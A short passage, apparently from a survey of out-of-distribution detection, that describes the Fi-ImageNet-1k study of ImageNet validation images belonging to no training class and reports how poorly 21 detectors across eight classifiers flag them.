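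ID test sets contain the opposite error, images that belong to none of the training classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. The annotators confirmed that 655 lie outside ImageNet's classes, including a freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 showed an ImageNet class, and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980.

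The 655 confirmed images are also very hard to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers, and variants of Mahalanobis distance did best on six of the classifiers. Even the best combination of detector and classifier, the relative distance on scaled features from a very large vision model, accepted 64.4% of these images as ID. At that threshold, it would flag about 230 of them and about 2,400 correctly labelled ID images. Under the original ImageNet labels, all of these flags would count as false alarms, although about one in eleven would be correct.
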